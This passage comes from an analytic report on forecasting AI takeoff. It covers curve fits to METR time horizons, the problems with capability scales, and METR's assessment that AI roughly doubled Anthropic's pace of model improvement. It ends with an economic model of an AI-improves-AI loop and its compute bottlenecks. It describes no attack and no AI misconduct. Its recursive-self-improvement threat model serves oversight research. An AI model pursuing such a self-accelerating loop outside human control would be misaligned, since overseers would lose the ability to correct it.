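H = C/(t* − t)^q

Here H is the horizon and q controls how suddenly it shoots up. In terms of the growth exponent, q is 1/(r − 1). The singular date depended heavily on q:

| q | Growth exponent r | Singular date | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
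|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The commentator reported that the hyperbola fitted much better than an exponential. But a reader found that the commentator's code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the horizons. When the reader fitted both curves the same way, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The exponential also did better when the reader fitted both in logarithms. The commentator accepted the correction. Ge and colleagues' error table has a flaw similar to the one in the commentator's comparison.

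In the original results, the fit kept improving as q rose, all the way to 40, where r is only 1.025. As q increases and the singular date moves further away, the formula approaches an ordinary exponential, so the best-fitting hyperbolas were the ones closest to an exponential.

The first three dates in the table have now passed, and METR's horizons are still finite. The last two haven't been tested, but they come from the same fit. The correction also settled little about the curve's shape. In the reader's own checks, a double exponential fitted almost as well as the exponential, and an S-curve with an extra constant fitted slightly better.

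METR's March 2025 paper also found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* agrees that METR's measure gives little support to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, but argues that the case for such growth is stronger if AI has to match people's success rate on each task instead of a fixed 50%.

Pedersen's partly playful *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows what happens when someone chooses a formula because it gives a date. Pedersen wanted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite time, which rules out an exponential, and so fitted

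x = k/(t* − t) + c

to five series. They were scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the gap between major releases, the share of code written by the AI tool Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

Fitting all five series together always gave the latest date the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity looks like a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. If Pedersen had searched up to 2100, the answer would have been 2100. Only the number of papers about emergence had a best-fitting date within the search range. That date was a Tuesday in 2034, which Pedersen published to the millisecond with a countdown. Without that series, the result is again the latest date allowed.

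A reader then pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, because the MMLU scores had never affected it. Copilot's share of code had only two data points, so a curve with two free constants fit them perfectly. Pedersen is open that the exercise is a joke with a serious point. The date measures how quickly researchers' interest in emergence is growing, and a precise date from a well-fitting curve can still contain no information about AI capability.

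### What would separate the shapes

Measuring more models of the same kind won't be enough to settle the curve's shape, because people can draw very different lines through the same points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models on a version of the ECI. One redrawing has a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appear, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. In another, the faster line starts ten weeks later and is 1.69 times as steep. METR itself concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. dprkay points out that several straight lines on this index, each steeper than the last, would amount to super-exponential growth in time horizons.

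The forecast depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration in AI research is a single step or one of a series. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes looking for a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration is itself increasing. This can't tell the shapes apart, because an ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative. Orban recognises that shrinking doubling times require more than a positive third derivative. The detector has also worked only on simulated data, where it raised false alarms in 5% of cases at low noise and 15% at high noise.

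A more direct test is to plot the percentage growth rate against the quantity itself, both on logarithmic scales. If dA/dt = kA^r, the points fall on a line with slope r − 1. An exponential gives a flat line, a hyperbola gives a rising one, and an S-curve starts flat and then drops. A single step up in the growth rate, like the one in 2024, gives two flat stretches at different heights. To tell that step from a hyperbola, forecasters need growth rates from at least three separate periods, each long enough to give a reliable figure.

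A longer record helps more than extra models do. If the growth rate keeps rising steadily, the bend in the curve grows with the square of the record's length. Extending the record from three years to six would increase the largest gap in the made-up example from 37% to 3.5-fold. Spreading the same number of models over twice as long measures the bend as precisely as having 16 times as many models in the original period. Even 16 times as many would be enough only if each model's error were independent, but METR tests its models on the same tasks and their errors tend to move together.

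METR's latest figures give some idea of how long the wait might be. Suppose the time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months. The table continues the curve from there in three ways.

| Shape | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours | 160 hours | 260 hours |
| Exponential | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Hyperbola, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

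After one year, the S-curve and the hyperbola are both within a factor of two of the exponential, which is about the error in a single measurement. After two years, the S-curve is at least ten times lower than the exponential and the hyperbola at least ten times higher, so even rough measurements would tell them apart.

By then, however, the measurements may be impossible. A 2,700-hour task takes a person more than a year of full-time work, and a 37,000-hour task takes about 18 years. By January 2026, METR had timed people completing only a handful of tasks of eight hours or more.

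## Do the capability scales measure something whose growth rate means anything?

Longer and cleaner data might establish the shape of METR's curve but not of AI progress, because the same models can seem to improve steadily, exponentially or explosively depending on the units of measurement.

### Ranks, steps and multiples

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Places in a race are ordinal, because they don't show whether the winner finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences. A rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as a rise from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that something has doubled.

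Ranking two AI models needs only an ordinal scale. Saying that progress sped up in 2024 needs an interval scale, and saying that capability doubles every few months needs a ratio scale.

Suppose five models come out a year apart, each better than the last. The table scores them on four scales.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 27% |
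| 3 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 60 | 88% |
| 6, if the pattern continues | 6 | 64 | infinite | 95% |

If x is the score in the first column, the others are 2^x, 60/(6 − x) and 1/(1 + e^(3−x)). All four rank the models identically, so someone who knew only which models were better could not choose between the scales. The sixth model's infinite score under 60/(6 − x) comes entirely from the choice of units, since the model is the same in every column.

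Forecasters can still predict when models will reach a particular score. A forecast of when they will reach 6 on the first scale gives the same date as a forecast of when they will reach 64 on the second, provided each extends the right curve for its scale. But ordinal data can't show whether the improvement itself is steady or explosive.

### Why equal steps are so hard to find

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal steps. A score may only loosely track the skill it tests, and that skill may only loosely track the ability people care about. Loose tracking is good enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but hardly anyone would say they are 50% better.

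Benchmark scores are the simplest example of this problem, because ten extra points could mean very little or a great deal, depending on the task and where on the scale they fall. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be nearly all that matters, while an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it usually failed.

The size of a step on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on the formula that turns benchmark scores into capability. The ECI uses a logistic curve, like the last column of the table. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second. Lewis reports that Epoch AI tried such a line and that it fitted the data just as well.

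Lewis accepts that changing the curve makes little difference to the overall picture. A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and the index could keep rising steadily. Epoch AI's fit can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching.

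Pretraining loss has a precise mathematical definition that doesn't depend on a choice of test questions. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has a true zero and proper units but is only weakly connected with intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. The connection between loss and capability can be weak too, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Effective compute has the same problem, because ten times as much of it doesn't necessarily make a model ten times as capable.

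Lewis finds that a model's time horizon is close to an exponential function of its plain score on METR's tasks, doubling with each extra 6 percentage points. A model whose score rises in a straight line therefore has an exponentially growing horizon. So although hours have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour, measuring the horizon in hours doesn't seem to be enough to make its growth rate meaningful.

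Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral student might take an hour to solve a maths problem that would take another educated adult weeks, yet few people would call the student a hundred times better at maths. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside engineers on tasks from METR's code. On this account, the exponential growth in METR's chart largely reflects how human completion times rise with difficulty, and plotting the logarithm of task length would give a fairer picture of AI progress.

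Fithian provides some support for using the logarithm of human time. A task's difficulty for AI rises roughly in a straight line with that logarithm, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is flat.

Lewis also points out an odd consequence of treating horizons as capability. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, with about 12, would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and nobody finds that absurd for the number of transistors on a chip. The oddity is a good reason not to call the horizon "capability", but the horizon's growth rate is still meaningful.

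### Hours and money

The best defence of time horizons is that people care about hours, whether or not hours measure intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and an AI that can complete longer tasks can take over larger pieces of work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra calls human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. But Cotra doesn't take the exact horizons literally, and the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

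Lewis agrees that this helps, and that doubling the length of tasks AI can do might roughly double its usefulness. But the evidence for a close connection is poor. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies found that using AI made software engineers anywhere from about 20% slower to, with many caveats, 20% faster. Conversely, some programmers told Lewis they no longer write code by hand, which is a large change in their work, but horizons stayed on trend while it happened.

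Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. It is also much easier to explain why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why an ECI of 300 would. But economic effects arrive late and depend on much besides AI. Subsidised prices, for example, can inflate demand. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to see, so revenue growth can't be used to measure how fast AI's effect on the economy is growing.

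Lewis accepts that forecasters can extrapolate a measure to a threshold in its own units, as they do with compute and time horizons, but they still have to show that reaching the threshold would transform anything.

### Did the measures share an artefact?

Time horizons, the ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index all started rising faster in 2024, which looks like good evidence that something real changed. They are calculated differently, so they would be unlikely to go wrong in the same way by chance.

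Lewis suggests they may have gone wrong for the same reason. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single small actions in software, and most of the others are longer and have many steps. The overall score starts to rise faster at about the point where models finish the first group and start on the second.

Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly improve its success on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 97% to 98% raises its success rate on the whole task from 22% to 36%. On a single-step task, the same improvement adds one percentage point. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

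Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, and many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which separates models less sharply, so Lewis's explanation fits that result too.

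Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks could be sharper without distorting the index. There is also some evidence against a distortion. Models without reasoning kept improving at the old pace after September 2024, and Anthropic's models don't seem to have started improving faster until late 2025. If the scale were stretched above a certain level, every company's models should have appeared to improve faster as they passed that level. A tilt towards reasoning tasks is harder to rule out, because it would inflate the scores of reasoning models without affecting the others.

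A more direct test would be to recalculate the ECI using only older or only newer benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this, because so little data would remain that even a real acceleration could disappear in the noise.

Capability scales with equal steps may still be possible one day. Lewis notes that early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and that physicists reached a proper temperature scale by improving their theories and instruments together. But physicists had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and AI has very few equivalents.

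### A time horizon that becomes infinite

METR's standard horizon requires a fixed 50% success rate at every task length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. The curve METR fitted to its human participants implies that they would complete only about 3% of tasks lasting a month. One proposed alternative is the length of the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people. By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 4.5 hours instead of 2.3. The human-relative horizon also doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about 7 months for the standard one over the same period.

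The difference comes from the arithmetic. METR's curve for a model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the task length. The constant α sets how well the model does on very short tasks, and β is how much each doubling of length hurts it. The chance of success is 50% when log₂ t = α/β. If people have their own constants, αₕ and βₕ, the two curves cross at

log₂ t = (α − αₕ)/(β − βₕ)

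A model that beats people on short tasks, but whose performance falls faster than theirs as tasks get longer, has a finite human-relative horizon. As β falls towards βₕ, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit.

Suppose t is in minutes, people have α = 3 and β = 0.5, and every model in a series has α = 5.

| Model's β | Standard 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
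| 0.7 | 2.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 2 years |
| 0.55 | 9.1 hours | 2 million years |
| 0.5 | 17 hours | infinite |

The standard horizon less than doubles between the last two rows. The two-year figure is hardly an achievement either, because the model and the people would each succeed at tasks that long less than once in a thousand attempts.

This singularity has very little to do with a takeoff. It marks the date when AI matches a particular group of people on a particular kind of task, at every task length. If β fell by the same small amount each month, the human-relative horizon would still become infinite on a definite date, even though the models' improvement had not sped up. Matching people at software research might later help cause a takeoff, but that depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, which this measure does not include.

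The real figures are extremely unstable near the crossing. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. But METR's participants may not have had strong enough incentives, and if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon falls to 36 minutes.

The date at which AI catches up is less sensitive, but it still varies. Before the Opus 4.5 result, a hyperbola fitted to the human-relative horizons gave about mid-2026, or 2027 against stronger human performance, while extending the trend in β gave about 2029. The analyst left the oldest models out of the hyperbolic fit and warned that whether a hyperbola fit better than an exponential depended heavily on which models were included. All these dates also rely on extending the human curve far beyond the tasks people attempted, most of which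 took less than a day.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers, researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. For that to happen, progress on METR's tasks would have to carry over to work that a computer can't grade.

METR has started to test this. In September 2026, its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research project and a test of conceptual argument (METR, 2026). In November, METR reported results, summarised by Newsroom America, on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

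These results show a weakness but give no growth rate. A model that designs no useful evaluations may be one small improvement or many years away from success, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from zero. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness doesn't show that progress there has stopped. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

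Naam tries to measure the gap directly, using task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, Naam reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares matched models instead of using the leading model's horizon.

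Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so the figure combines the uncertainties of both scales. METR's own figure for the best public models in November was 27 hours, but at 50% success rather than 80%. An 80% horizon is usually several times shorter than a 50% one, so the conversion probably exaggerates the gap.

OpenAI's other results make the gap look smaller too. Naam's OpenAI data come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two to four hours, and METR's 27 hours is only 7 to 14 times as long. A 12-minute horizon at 80% success is compatible with this if success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

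A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). OpenAI said in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim concerns what the system can sometimes do, so it doesn't contradict a much shorter horizon at 80% success.

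Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is broadly in line with Naam's conclusion. It found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process. This doesn't confirm a nine-minute horizon, because a company could automate long tasks and still have to wait for other parts of the work.

Naam acknowledges three objections to the comparison. The ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. The last objection matters most at high success rates. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible at every length, no model can have an 80% horizon.

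Even a large gap may delay a forecast by only a few years. If workplace horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, AI would close a 10-fold gap in a year and a 133-fold gap in just over two. If they double only every seven months, closing the 133-fold gap would take about four years. The date therefore depends more on how fast horizons grow in real work than on the size of today's gap.

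## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI research is the real-world work that matters most to a takeoff forecast, because the loop of AI improving AI would have to operate there. The most direct evidence about this work comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks in 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts of a future model's results. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

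Their main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

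The baseline for "twice as fast" is March 2024 to October 2025, though some accounts, including the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, loosely compare with a year earlier. The exact period matters because METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in those months, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

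Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the real acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading.

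METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this is the least certain of its main figures. If the pace has doubled, that would mean Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest, according to dprkay. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

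Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can debate the AECI scores but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Even readers with the full evidence might disagree, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

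Anthropic's figures from the summer were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

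AI still mostly helps people do research rather than doing it alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Was Anthropic a year late?

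Progress at the frontier had already sped up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI puts that acceleration at 90%, almost exactly the 1.9-fold increase METR found at Anthropic. The match supports nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. No one had attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI helping with research, which is a reason to doubt that explanation for Anthropic's.

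METR's published evidence is stronger against a different explanation, that Anthropic's scores jumped once and then resumed rising at the old rate. The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos Preview, the first in a class of larger Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation. But the unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, as it might have if Mythos had been an unusually large training run.

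The unreleased models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks the models in each pair are versions of a single pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump alone, but thinks a jump followed by a smaller increase in the rate of progress fits the data well.

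Neither of METR's arguments rebuts nostalgebraist's proposal of a lasting change in the rate of improvement. If Anthropic moved a growing share of its training compute to reinforcement learning, both its public and unreleased models would improve faster, even if its total training compute grew no faster than before.

METR agrees with nostalgebraist that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but the two disagree about why the faster pace has lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, says that the report's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up have been redacted. The speed-up's duration alone isn't enough to credit AI with most of it, because the faster pace that began with OpenAI in 2024 also lasted for well over a year.

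The two explanations should become easier to tell apart. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be impossible to double again. If so, the gains from expanding it should fade, and Anthropic's progress should slow unless AI's help with research, or some other improvement, compensates.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

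If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates how much faster in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. METR found no increase in the growth of training compute, so algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If overall progress is m times as fast as before, and algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth, algorithmic progress must be

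1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times for a doubling, which corresponds to algorithms having supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth. This step also assumes that a point on the AECI always represents the same proportional increase in effective compute. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times.

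The second step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers don't speed up research in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

Economists call this kind of equation a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. That gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9, which is the factor by which AI speeds up human researchers.

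The table applies the first two steps to the range of speed-ups that METR considers plausible, without Cotra's extra allowance for uncertainty.

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times (METR's figure with all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
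| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. It also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration. If the pace doubled but AI caused only 80% of the increase, the uplift needed is about 5 to 7. The result also depends on giving experiment compute and labour equal weight. If compute counts for twice as much as labour, doubling research effort takes 8 times as much labour and tripling it takes 27 times as much.

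The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Suppose algorithms used to improve 3-fold a year and now improve twice as fast, or 9-fold a year. After six months they are 3 times as good, instead of 1.7 times. If the effort needed for further progress rises in proportion to how good the algorithms already are, research now takes 1.7 times as much effort as it would have at the old pace. Supplying that effort from labour alone takes 3 times as much labour, so an uplift that started at 4 must have reached 12.

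Cotra's own guess after this step is an uplift of about 10, though substantially more or less is also plausible. If algorithms in the example start out improving 2.5 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, the uplift is more than 30.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it took on.

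### How much faster do researchers say they are?

Cotra notes that a 10-fold uplift is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported informally. But those reports came from internal Slack polls, and METR gave them limited weight because staff had put little thought into their answers. EconoTimes describes 12-fold as the high end of what staff estimated in October.

Earlier estimates were lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. Speed is usually the larger number because people also use AI for extra work that isn't worth much. The same respondents estimated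 that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which would be a smaller proportional increase than in the previous year.

People are bad at judging how much AI is speeding up its own development. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the survey's small sample and wording, as well as its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

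Experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR used to compare how quickly software developers finished tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest experiment was unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the results understate its effect. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

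Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than 2x under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

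Together, these figures strongly suggest that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but they don't confirm an uplift of 10. Several of them would also fit an uplift of 2 or 3, which by Cotra's method would mean an overall speed-up of only 1.3 or 1.4.

### The three links in the loop

AI could be speeding up research a great deal without starting a takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, which Davidson thinks the evidence strongly supports. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after that, even with a fixed amount of computing power. That depends on a loop with three links:

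1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour produces more total research effort, which also depends on experiment compute.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have come with a large rise in research labour. The second link also looks stronger to him, since extra labour appears to have helped without a matching increase in compute. He raises his estimate of the third only slightly, because some recent progress came from discoveries such as large-scale reinforcement learning, which brought more improvement than the same effort would normally produce.

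These updates depend on one another. Someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation has little reason to think the first link is stronger than before. Since progress did speed up, they have to conclude that ordinary research effort was more productive than expected, which strengthens the third link instead. But a one-time discovery is weaker evidence about the future, because the next equally productive one might take years to find.

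Even if all three links are strong enough to double the pace of progress, they may be too weak to keep raising it. If AI makes researchers 10 times as fast and that uplift then stays constant, progress jumps, but the pace gradually falls back towards the old rate because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the uplift keeps rising just fast enough to offset this growing difficulty, progress stays at the faster exponential rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if the uplift rises faster than that, which is the condition for the growth exponent r to be above 1.

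A single measurement of the pace isn't enough to tell these three cases apart. METR compared one period before October 2025 with one after it, which shows that the rate rose but not whether it is still rising. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress was only about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has reached double only recently. That would suggest continuing acceleration, but the AECI scores are too uncertain to establish it.

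Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a rise of at least 15% in research productivity for each extra point on the ECI. The AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. Even if all of Cotra's tenfold uplift in labour arrived within one year, productivity would rise by about 8% per point, or 4% if experiment compute makes up half of research effort. The comparison is rough, because the AECI and the ECI aren't the same scale and the tenfold figure is itself a guess, but it suggests that even an uplift this large wouldn't make the loop self-sustaining.

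Davidson concludes that the question is still unresolved. He expects that fully automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterwards.

### Will experiments run out of compute?

Many economists expect the loop to fail at the second link. AI can multiply research labour very quickly, but new ideas still need testing, and the chips for testing them are scarce. In the strongest version of this argument, extra labour produces no extra research once all the available compute is in use. Research would then speed up only as fast as the slower-growing input, and METR found no increase in the growth of training compute.

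The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula, again giving labour and compute equal weight, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research effort, L is labour, C is experiment compute, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cotra's. The table shows research effort, relative to what it would have been without AI, when only labour increases.

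| Labour uplift | Elasticity 1 (Cotra's assumption) | Elasticity 2/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 0 (cooks and ovens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, so that algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast, the last two columns can't be right. This is Davidson's main reason for rejecting the strongest bottleneck views. But if AI has made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms are improving only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and an elasticity of a half remains possible.

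Davidson always thought it more plausible that compute would become a limit later on, and there is little evidence so far on whether it will. At an uplift of 4, elasticities of 1 and 2/3 give nearly the same research effort, 2.0 and 1.8. But an elasticity of 1 lets research effort grow without limit, while 2/3 caps it at 4 times its old level. The same uncertainty affects Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which fell below 1 if experiment compute was fixed and mattered enough.

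Researchers could probably get round a shortage partly. Faster researchers can spend more time choosing experiments, look for mistakes before starting them, and learn more from each result. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a test model of a given quality. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so economists can't check it against their models.

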